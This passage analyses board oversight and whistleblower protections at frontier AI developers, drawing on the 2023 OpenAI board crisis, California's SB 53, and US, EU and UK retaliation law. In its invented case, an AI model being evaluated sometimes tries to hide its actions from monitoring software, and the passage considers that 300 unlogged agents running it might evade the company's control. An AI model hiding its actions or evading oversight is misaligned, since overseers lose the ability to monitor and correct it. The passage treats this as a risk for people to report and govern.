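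The engineers' report is about logging, so this procedure would probably not cover it. It might apply if the leader had charged the 300 agents to another team's budget to hide their cost. A company could also let its audit committee receive complaints about AI safety through the same system, even before the company is listed on a stock exchange.

The SEC's rules require a lawyer who represents a company before the SEC to report credible evidence of a material violation, such as securities fraud or a breach of fiduciary duty, to the company's chief legal officer. If she doesn't get an appropriate response in a reasonable time, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. Lawyers call this reporting "up the ladder". She can skip the chief legal officer if telling him would be futile.

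| Duty | Who has it | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To oversee the company (*Caremark*, *Marchand*) | Directors of Delaware corporations | Yes | Yes |
| To watch for problems and report them upwards (*McDonald's*) | Officers, mainly in their own area | Yes | Yes |
| To provide a complaint procedure for accounting and auditing | The audit committee | Only if the company chooses to | Yes |
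| To report up the ladder under SEC rules | Lawyers who represent the company before the SEC | Once the company has publicly filed to sell shares | Yes |
| To refer serious violations to higher authority under professional conduct rules | The company's lawyers | Yes, with details that vary by state | Yes |

Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company are already listed on the stock market. In May 2026, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were planning to list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Anthropic was also moving towards a listing. Staff at these three companies should check whether their company has since listed, because a listing would give them rights they did not have before.

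### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive after senior colleagues took concerns about him to its independent directors. It is the best-documented case of its kind because Elon Musk later sued OpenAI and many of the people involved had to testify. The main complaint was about Altman's honesty, and it overlaps with unauthorised use because some of the allegations concerned whether models had passed a required safety review.

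Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote the main document. According to Reuters, he testified in May 2026 that the board had asked for it and that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had sent 52 pages to the independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, alleging on the first page that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear", and that he used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a memo criticising Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

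Sutskever was right to keep the document from Altman, but he checked little of its contents. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati also passed on an allegation from another executive about Altman's previous job, and Sutskever did not ask that executive about it. He named several possible witnesses but spoke to none of those he was asked about, and testified that doing so had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

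The allegations may be true even though the directors relied on Murati for them, and she has since repeated some of them under oath. But when the directors acted, their many examples came from a small number of people, and it isn't clear that anyone had checked those examples independently.

#### The safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no.

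This is the most specific evidence about the safety board, because Murati was describing a conversation she took part in. Sutskever's memo seems to cover the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, but he had heard about it from Murati, so he cannot corroborate her account. He also testified that he did not know whether the model eventually went through the review. Altman may therefore have made a false statement about skipping the review, even though the model was later reviewed.

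Toner had an earlier reason for doubt. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). If this is accurate, she asked for the record, as a director should when an executive says that something has been approved.

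*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of Farrow's reporting for The New Yorker, adds that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required review and that Altman did not tell the board. The claim is serious, but an unsigned summary is weak evidence for it.

#### The dismissal and the return

The board said it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave staff no examples. Brockman resigned the same day, and the board made Murati interim chief executive.

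Sutskever testified that OpenAI's executives told the directors the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He said Toner replied, in effect, that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. He also said the directors spent part of the weekend discussing a merger with Anthropic. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

He was wrong. The vast majority of employees, including Murati and Sutskever himself, signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement. The board took Altman back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

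OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the letter at the trial. The letter is strong evidence that the staff wanted Altman back but weak evidence about whether he had misled anyone, because most signers had never seen the memos and many had shares in a company that seemed about to collapse.

#### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024, after "dozens of interviews" (Fortune, 2024), the board announced that it had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. According to OpenAI's summary, the cause of the dismissal was a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the old board had acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

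OpenAI did not publish a report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions. thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, called the investigation "mostly fake" and argued that it looked for narrow evidence of crimes instead of examining whether Altman had been honest. He is a harsh critic of the company and was relying on The New Yorker's reporting. The people involved also dispute how much the directors learned. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing, but an anonymous source called this "an absolute, outright lie". A written report, even a confidential one, would have settled most of this dispute.

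#### The trial

At the trial in spring 2026, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to people. Toner and McCauley were among the witnesses who described concerns about his truthfulness. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported that Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

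Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Taylor testified Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. OpenAI's lead lawyer called Musk's approach a "character assassination".

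Many of these witnesses had something to gain. Musk owns a competitor, and Murati and Sutskever each run one. Achiam works for OpenAI, and Taylor chairs it. But Sutskever testified in 2025 that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. That gave him a reason not to damage the company, yet he stood by his main criticism.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had been dishonest.

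It is well established that executives took written evidence to independent directors, who dismissed Altman with almost no public explanation and lost control of the company within days. It is also well established that several senior colleagues distrusted him. The claim that he deliberately misled the board about safety reviews is still an allegation, but Murati's testimony is a reason to take it seriously.

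### What a board should have ready

The directors in 2023 may have been right about Altman, but they were not prepared for what happened next. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A board can do most of the preparation before it receives any complaint.

The board needs a law firm that does not also advise the chief executive or depend on the company for much of its income. In the invented case, the audit committee's chair should call that firm on Wednesday morning, as soon as the chief executive confirms the approval. The chair should also tell the chief executive in writing not to contact the engineers, try to identify them or restart the agents. If he is a director, the other directors should meet without him.

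The lawyers should then look for evidence that does not depend on either man's memory. They can check the account's history, which security has already copied, and whether the leader wrote to anyone about the approval at the time. If the dates do not fit a conversation on 29 May, the two men may have agreed on their story afterwards. The lawyers should show the chief executive the evidence and let him respond before the directors reach any conclusion, a chance Altman did not get in 2023.

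Directors also need to secure the company's systems against the person who runs it. He may be able to order an administrator to restore the account, delete messages or open the case file. The board should pass a resolution in advance that lets the audit committee give security orders he cannot overrule, and tell two named administrators about it. Directors should not discuss the case on company email or chat, which his staff may be able to read. The outside lawyers can run a separate system for them that keeps a record, unlike Sutskever's disappearing email.

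The board should always know who would run the company if the chief executive had to step aside tomorrow. That person should know roughly why the chief executive is stepping aside, and be willing to stay in the job under pressure. Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then signed the letter asking for him back. The board had replaced her as interim chief executive within days of appointing her.

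The invented chief executive probably does not need to step aside. He answered the chair's question, and one improper waiver is a poor reason to severely disrupt the company. The directors could reprimand him and have him confirm in writing that he cannot waive logging on his own. They should consider suspending him if he lied about the approval, tried to find the engineers or restarted the agents. Every executive works for him, so the independent directors should also take over Friday's decision about the training run.

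Finally, they should write the explanation to staff before they act. If the investigation confirms the facts so far, it might be:

> The independent directors have found that [chief executive] allowed a team to run AI agents without the usual logs. Our rules require the head of security to agree to this, and he did not ask her. He remains chief executive. The agents have stopped, and we will not use their output unless an independent review clears it. He can no longer approve such an exception alone. Nobody should try to find out who raised the concern.

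The message states what he did and which rule it broke, so employees can judge whether the response is proportionate. If the directors had dismissed him, they would have needed to say more. The old OpenAI board gave only one sentence, which left others to supply the explanation.

### Internal audit as a source for directors

Directors learn most of what they know about a company from its executives, which is a serious weakness when the executives are the problem. Sutskever tried to get around this with his memo, but it depended on one director being willing to spend a year collecting other people's screenshots. Schuett proposes that frontier AI developers have internal auditors who report to the board, which would give directors regular information that does not pass through management.

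Internal auditors are well suited to questions they can answer from records. After Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved certain features, an auditor could have checked the approvals and reported any that were missing. Toner had to do this herself. In the invented case, an auditor could have found the unlogged agents by comparing the computing bills with the logs, without accusing anyone or waiting for an engineer to come forward.

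Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These studies are encouraging, but they mostly cover ordinary companies. Well-run companies may also be more likely to have good auditors, so the studies do not show that adding auditors would produce the same benefit at an AI developer.

An auditor could not have told OpenAI's directors whether to trust Altman. She could have established that an approval was missing, but not whether he had lied about it or made a mistake. She might also have been too late. An audit team that checks access grants once a quarter could easily fail to notice nine days of unlogged agents until the company had trained on their output. Auditors can find problems sooner by checking the bills automatically every day, but they would interrupt researchers more often, and Schuett accepts that internal audit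 adds friction.

The greater danger is that management gains influence over the auditors. If the chief executive sets the head of audit's pay and budget, she has a reason not to look too hard at his decisions. The audit committee should therefore appoint her, set her pay and approve her budget, and only the committee should be able to dismiss her. It should also meet her regularly without executives present. She needs direct access to the logs, bills and approval records, because the chief executive could withhold some of them if she had to get them through him.

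## What the law protects and how retaliation is proved

The directors can order managers to leave the engineers alone, but if someone punishes the engineers anyway, they will need a law that covers their report. Most whistleblower laws in the United States protect people who report illegal conduct. The project leader ran 300 agents without the usual logs, and the chief executive let him do it without asking the head of security. That broke a company rule but may not have broken any law.

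In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). California has since narrowed this gap, partly by turning some company promises into legal duties.

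### When a broken promise breaks the law

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a developer that breaks a commitment in its framework violates state law even if nobody is harmed.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must address, and several concern what staff do with models inside the company. The developer must describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively within the company and how it protects unreleased weights from its own staff. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and how its governance ensures that people follow these procedures.

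But the law lets each company decide what to promise. A developer can describe its approach to internal use without promising to log every agent or to require a second approver. Whether the invented leader's runs broke the law depends on how his company worded its framework. If the company wrote "We log all internal use of our frontier models", the unlogged account almost certainly put it in breach. If it wrote "We monitor internal use in proportion to the risk", its lawyers could argue that agents writing training examples needed little monitoring. Employees have less to report when the framework is vague, because vague promises are hard to violate.

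The engineers should find the exact sentence in the company's framework and save the version that applied in June, because a company may revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The framework is public, so they can safely keep a copy at home. They should also check that they have the right document. Anthropic, for example, published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, so a breach of its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

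SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless it makes the statement in good faith and has reasonable grounds for it. The invented company would have trouble using that exception if it announced in July, after its directors had learned about the account, that it logged all internal use.

The engineers may never learn whether the company's risk summaries to the state mentioned the 300 agents. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late changes to the bill removed risk assessments for internal use from the public disclosure rules.

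Only large developers have to comply with a published framework. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, named OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. That count is old, so an employee who is unsure about her company can check whether it has published a framework under SB 53, which would suggest that it considers itself covered.

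### What SB 53 adds for covered employees

SB 53's own whistleblower section protects only covered employees, the people responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident even if it causes only a loss of property. LawAI points out that on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security would therefore be covered. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which reading applies.

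A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, including a breach of the framework. She can also report a "specific and substantial" danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no law. This is the section's main addition to California law.

The bar for a catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

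- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage.

The requirement of "no meaningful human oversight" could exclude misuse by a project leader who supervises his agents. LawAI reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. On that reading, if the leader ordered his 300 agents to attack a power company, the attack would not qualify if he supervised them closely, but it might if he started them and then ignored them. A covered employee could therefore have less protection under this section when she warns about what a leader is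 doing with a model than when she warns about what the model might do by itself. She could still report the attack as a crime under the general law described below.

She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows one of these things, even if she turns out to be wrong. SB 53 requires only good faith for using the company's anonymous internal channel. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore properly use the channel to report a sincere but poorly supported worry, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under this section if the company punished her.

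If the company retaliates, she can ask a court for a temporary order before the trial, for example to keep her in her job. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would scare other covered employees out of speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

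The section, as FindLaw reproduces it, mentions legal fees and court orders but not damages. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the law as allowing damages too. This seems plausible, because SB 53 preserves the remedies available under other laws, but an employee should ask her lawyer which law the damages would come from. State fines are unlikely to deter anyone. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every 11 minutes.

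### The law that covers everyone else

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry. An employer must not retaliate against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. She can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal.

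SB 53 states that this general law still applies to employees who fall outside its definition of "covered employee". LawAI and *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* (Ganz and Koch) both conclude that any employee is therefore protected from retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 53. This protection matters more for unauthorised use than the rules on catastrophic risk do, because a leader is far more likely to skip a promised control than to endanger 50 lives.

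Suppose the engineer who questioned the leader is a product engineer with no safety duties, and a safety evaluator on another team also reports the runs. The evaluator tests the unreleased model for dangerous abilities, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. In May she found that the model sometimes tried to hide its actions from monitoring software.

If the company promised in its framework to log all internal use, both women can report the missing logs as a violation of SB 53. Section 1102.5 protects both the evaluator and the product engineer, while SB 53 protects only the evaluator.

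If the framework contains no such promise, the evaluator can still try to report a danger. Three hundred unlogged agents running a model that hides its actions might evade the company's control. But she would also need reasonable cause to believe that this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. Her test result supports only the claim that the agents might evade control. Her case would be much stronger if she had also found that the model could break into the systems that run a power grid.

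The product engineer could send the same report in the same words and have no protection under either law. So she should look for a legal violation before she reports, and name it. She could add this to her report:

> Our published framework says we log all internal use of our frontier models. These runs are not in the normal logs, so I believe the company may be violating SB 53.

People who are not employees have less protection. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but legislators removed that protection. Ganz and Koch think that a good lawyer could still argue that the law covers some of them, and LawAI thinks the argument is strongest for those who work full time for one company on long contracts. The legislature also cut protections for outside organisations that evaluate models. Ganz and Koch warn that a developer could use a non-disclosure agreement to stop such an evaluator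 from taking a serious concern to the developer's own board.

### Other states, Europe and Britain

New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection, but the state's general law, Labor Law section 740, is broader than California's. It covers former employees and some independent contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough in New York. A product engineer there could therefore report a danger from the 300 agents without citing a sentence in the framework, though she would still have to say what the danger was.

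Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception, because its Whistleblower Act has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety since January 2025. An employee there can rely on that Act even if the state's newer frontier AI law, SB 315, gives her no further protection.

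In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who could suffer because of the report. An employee must have had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true when she reported it. If she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise. California's rule is less favourable to employees, who must first prove a connection between the report and the harm.

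The Directive also requires more than a broken company rule for a report to be protected. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to keep the models secure, so a missing control might violate the Act. But it is unclear how far these duties apply to a model the company has not released, such as the one in the invented case. Each member state enforces the Directive through its own law, so an engineer in Dublin should ask an Irish lawyer, while an engineer in San Francisco should not rely on the Directive.

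British law is more useful to Google DeepMind's staff in London. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or the concealment of any of these. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of these and that reporting it is in the public interest. A danger to health or safety does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. A legal obligation can come from a contract, so if the company's contract with a large customer required it to log all use of a model, an employee could report a failure to do so.

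If a British employer gives a whistleblower a bad rating, it loses the case if her report materially influenced the decision. If it dismisses her, she wins only if the report was the main reason, which is harder to prove. She can ask a tribunal to continue her pay until the hearing, but only if she applies within seven days of the dismissal.

### Federal law and the shareholders

The best-known federal protections for private-sector employees deal with fraud against investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees and contractors of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud, some other kinds of fraud, or violations of SEC rules to a supervisor, an internal investigator, a federal agency or Congress. Someone who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. An employee demoted on 1 July 2026, for example, would have until 28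 December.

The hypothetical leader's missing logs are relevant to investor fraud only if the company told investors something false. If its share prospectus claimed that it recorded all internal use of its models, an engineer might reasonably believe that it was misleading investors. She should say so in her report, because a report about logging alone might not count as a report of fraud.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money, including double back pay, and also protects staff at unlisted companies. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Act protects only people who have reported a securities violation to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president, had reported his suspicions to senior management but not to the SEC when he lost his job, so the Act did not cover him. The engineers would be in the same position if they reported only to compliance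 and the board.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must be about | Would it protect the product engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower section | Covered employees | A catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 | Probably not |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | A violation of law | Yes, if the framework promised logging |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A violation of law or a substantial and specific danger | If she works there and can identify either |
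| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and people close to them | A violation of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Uncertain for an unreleased model |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | A crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger or a cover-up | If she works there and it is in the public interest |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Staff and contractors of listed companies | Fraud or a violation of SEC rules | Only if the company misled investors |
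| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | A violation of securities law | Not if she reports only internally |

### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

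According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the first term covers failures that could let someone steal or hack AI technology. The second covers violations of federal law on AI and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. A product engineer could therefore report a danger without being a covered employee or showing that more than 50 people might die. She might also argue that an unlogged account is a security vulnerability, since nobody could tell whether someone had used it to copy the model.

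According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 1792*, the bill would let her report to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, and if the company retaliated, she could win back her job and twice her lost pay. She would have six years to file a claim, according to Legal 500. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for a successful tip.

Congress has not passed the bill. It went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and LegisLetter listed no further action by June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill later that month, according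 to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next one.

Their prospects after that are hard to judge. Democrats won majorities in the midterm elections, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for AI safety laws, but it thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

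Supporters argue that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would counter the severance and non-disclosure agreements that AI companies have allegedly used to keep people quiet. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to Bill Cassidy in favour of the bill. Cassidy chairs the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, where the bill is pending.

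Sayidali and colleagues also support the bill and think it gets most things right. They like that it would protect a report based on a reasonable belief and would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. But they want Congress to address more of the pressures that keep AI staff silent, using methods from other federal whistleblower laws.

They also say the defence bill version adds contractors, but Legal 500 reads the original bill as already covering independent contractors. If Congress passes either version, a contractor should check the final definition before relying on it.

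#### Whether Congress would displace California's protections

A different proposal, the Great American AI Act, could weaken state law. Two members of the House released a draft in June 2026 that would block for three years, or longer if Congress extended the period, state laws on how companies build AI models. They have since split it into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

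*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In September her co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the pieces might reach a combined vote in December.

California's section 1102.5 would probably survive if Congress displaced state AI laws, because it is an employment law that applies to every industry and does not regulate how companies build models. But it protects reports of illegal conduct, so if Congress displaced SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, the product engineer might have no state violation left to report. A federal duty to follow a safety plan would solve this problem, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law.

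SB 53's whistleblower section is harder to classify, because it applies only to AI developers but deals with how they treat their staff. The Great American AI Act would add federal whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals. An employee would need to compare any protections Congress removes with those it adds.

### How an employee proves retaliation

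An employee who sues in California usually has to prove the first four of these steps, and then the company gets a chance to answer:

1. She made a protected report.
2. The employer knew about it or suspected her.
3. The employer did something that harmed her at work.
4. Her report contributed to that decision.
5. The employer fails to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Suppose the product engineer has had excellent ratings for three years, but in December 2026 the leader gives her the lowest rating on the team and she loses her bonus.

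Her report in June was protected if she had reasonable cause to believe that the missing logs were illegal. Without the sentence about the framework, the company could argue that she had only complained about a broken internal rule. She also sent the report to compliance, who had the authority to investigate. If she had only complained to friends on the team, the law might not have protected her.

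It could be harder to prove that the leader knew she had reported him, because compliance kept her name from him. The company would say that he wrote the rating without knowing. She could answer with a message in which he asked a colleague whether she had been talking to compliance. Section 1102.5 also covers retaliation by an employer who believes that someone has reported or may report. If the leader had guessed wrong and punished the engineer who found the configuration file, that engineer would have a claim too. SB 53's whistleblower section does not include the wording about an employer's belief.

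The rating should count as harm because it cost her money. California's courts look for a material effect on the terms of employment, so a week of cold looks from the leader would probably not be enough. Those looks could still help show why he gave her the rating.

To connect the rating to her report, the engineer can compare it with her earlier ratings and with those of colleagues who did similar work. California presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report that section 1102.5 protects, but the employer can rebut the presumption. She reported on 9 June, so that period ended on 7 September and doesn't cover the December rating. She would need other evidence, such as the diary of changes in her duties that she began in June.

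Finally, the company might say that she missed two deadlines in the autumn. Whether that defeats her claim depends on who has to prove what.

#### Lawson v. PPG

Until 2022, some courts in California made whistleblowers use a test designed for discrimination cases. The employee had to make out a basic case, the employer had to offer a legitimate reason for its action, and then the employee had to prove that this reason was a pretext. An employee who really had missed two deadlines could easily lose at the last step if the employer gave them as its reason.

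Wallen Lawson worked for PPG, a paint manufacturer. He claimed that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a store. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline twice, anonymously, and also confronted the supervisor. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, PPG dismissed Lawson, citing poor performance.

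In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), California's Supreme Court held that whistleblowers do not have to prove pretext. Under Labor Code section 1102.6, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 uses almost the same wording for covered employees.

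The product engineer can therefore admit that she missed the deadlines and still win. If her report also contributed to the rating, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the missed deadlines alone would have led to the same rating. That standard means roughly that the claim is highly probable, though courts do not attach a number to it. A judge who thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have given her the same rating without the report should find for her, but under the ordinary civil standard the company would win.

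The company would have a strong defence if it could produce a draft of the rating from before 9 June, or show that everyone who missed two deadlines received the lowest rating. Its defence would be weak if the leader had missed the same deadlines himself and rated his other engineers well.

#### Murray v. UBS

The US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about Sarbanes-Oxley in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote investor research at UBS and told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to skew it. UBS then dismissed him. A jury found in his favour, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent".

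The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Murray had to show that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that anyone at UBS felt hostile towards him. A manager can still be retaliating if he moves a whistleblower to a dull project because he sincerely thinks the team will get on better without her.

The employee still has to meet this low burden. In February 2025, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the decision in any way. The appeals court held that the report must have actually contributed to the decision. Murray had lost his job in 2012 and was still fighting the case 13 years later.

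### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security badly inadequate against theft by foreign governments, and had shared it with some of the directors after a serious security incident. He said that human resources then gave him a warning, and that when the company dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason he was being dismissed rather than given another warning.

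According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was a leak. He had sent a document with ideas about safety and security to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared such documents, but the company considered a line about its planning for advanced AI to be confidential. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

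If the company did tell him that the memo contributed to his dismissal, this would be unusually direct evidence of a causal link. OpenAI would then have needed to show that it would have dismissed him for the document alone. The best evidence would have been how it treated other employees who shared similar documents without permission. Outsiders did not witness the dismissal conversation and have not seen records of how those employees were treated, so they cannot tell whose account is right.

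He might have lost before reaching that question, because weak security was not obviously illegal in 2024 and SB 53 did not yet exist. Someone who wrote the same memo at a large developer today could compare the company's security with the promises in its framework. If the company had broken one of those promises, the memo might well be a protected report.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to the risky launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies the discrimination.

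The short gap between the executive's objections and her dismissal makes retaliation worth investigating but does not prove it, because an honest company might also receive a valid complaint about someone who had recently objected to a product. An investigator should find out when the employee first complained about her, who decided to dismiss her, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar findings. OpenAI's account would be much stronger if the employee had complained before she raised any objection, and much weaker if one of the people she had criticised had gone looking for complaints about her.

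She would also have to show that the law protected what she said. Objecting to an adult product is normally a business disagreement, and the product's risks fall well outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Her concerns about children might qualify under section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law and told someone who had the authority to stop it. An executive in her position should write down which law she has in mind at the time, because naming one after losing her job is much less convincing.

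### Why a company's promise may not protect anyone

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to retaliate against staff who report in good faith. These promises often go further than the law, since they can cover a report that someone broke a company rule. But an employee may not be able to enforce them in court.

Most employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that is not illegal. A written policy can sometimes create a contract that limits this power. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), California's Supreme Court accepted that an employer's policies and practices could create such a contract, but it also gave weight to written statements that employment was at will. Many companies put such statements in their employment contracts, or state in a policy that it creates no contractual rights.

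A company can also withdraw a policy. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised its managers job security and later ended the policy. The same court allowed this in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) because the promise had no fixed end date, the policy had been in force for a reasonable time, and the company gave reasonable notice. An AI developer could presumably end a promise not to retaliate in the same way, although it should not be able to do so overnight to punish someone who had already relied on it.

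The wording may be too loose to enforce anyway. If OpenAI promises only that it "may" contact a reporting employee after an investigation, it can stay silent without breaking that promise. Even a clear promise may not help her much if her contract sends disputes to private arbitration, where the public and her colleagues are unlikely to hear what happened. Sarbanes-Oxley bars employers from requiring employees to agree, before a dispute arises, to arbitrate its whistleblower claims, but SB 53 has no such ban.

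A large developer's promise not to retaliate is stronger if it appears in the framework the developer publishes under SB 53, because retaliating against an employee who reports a concern could then violate the framework. But only California's Attorney General can sue for the SB 53 penalty, so the employee would have to persuade the state to act.

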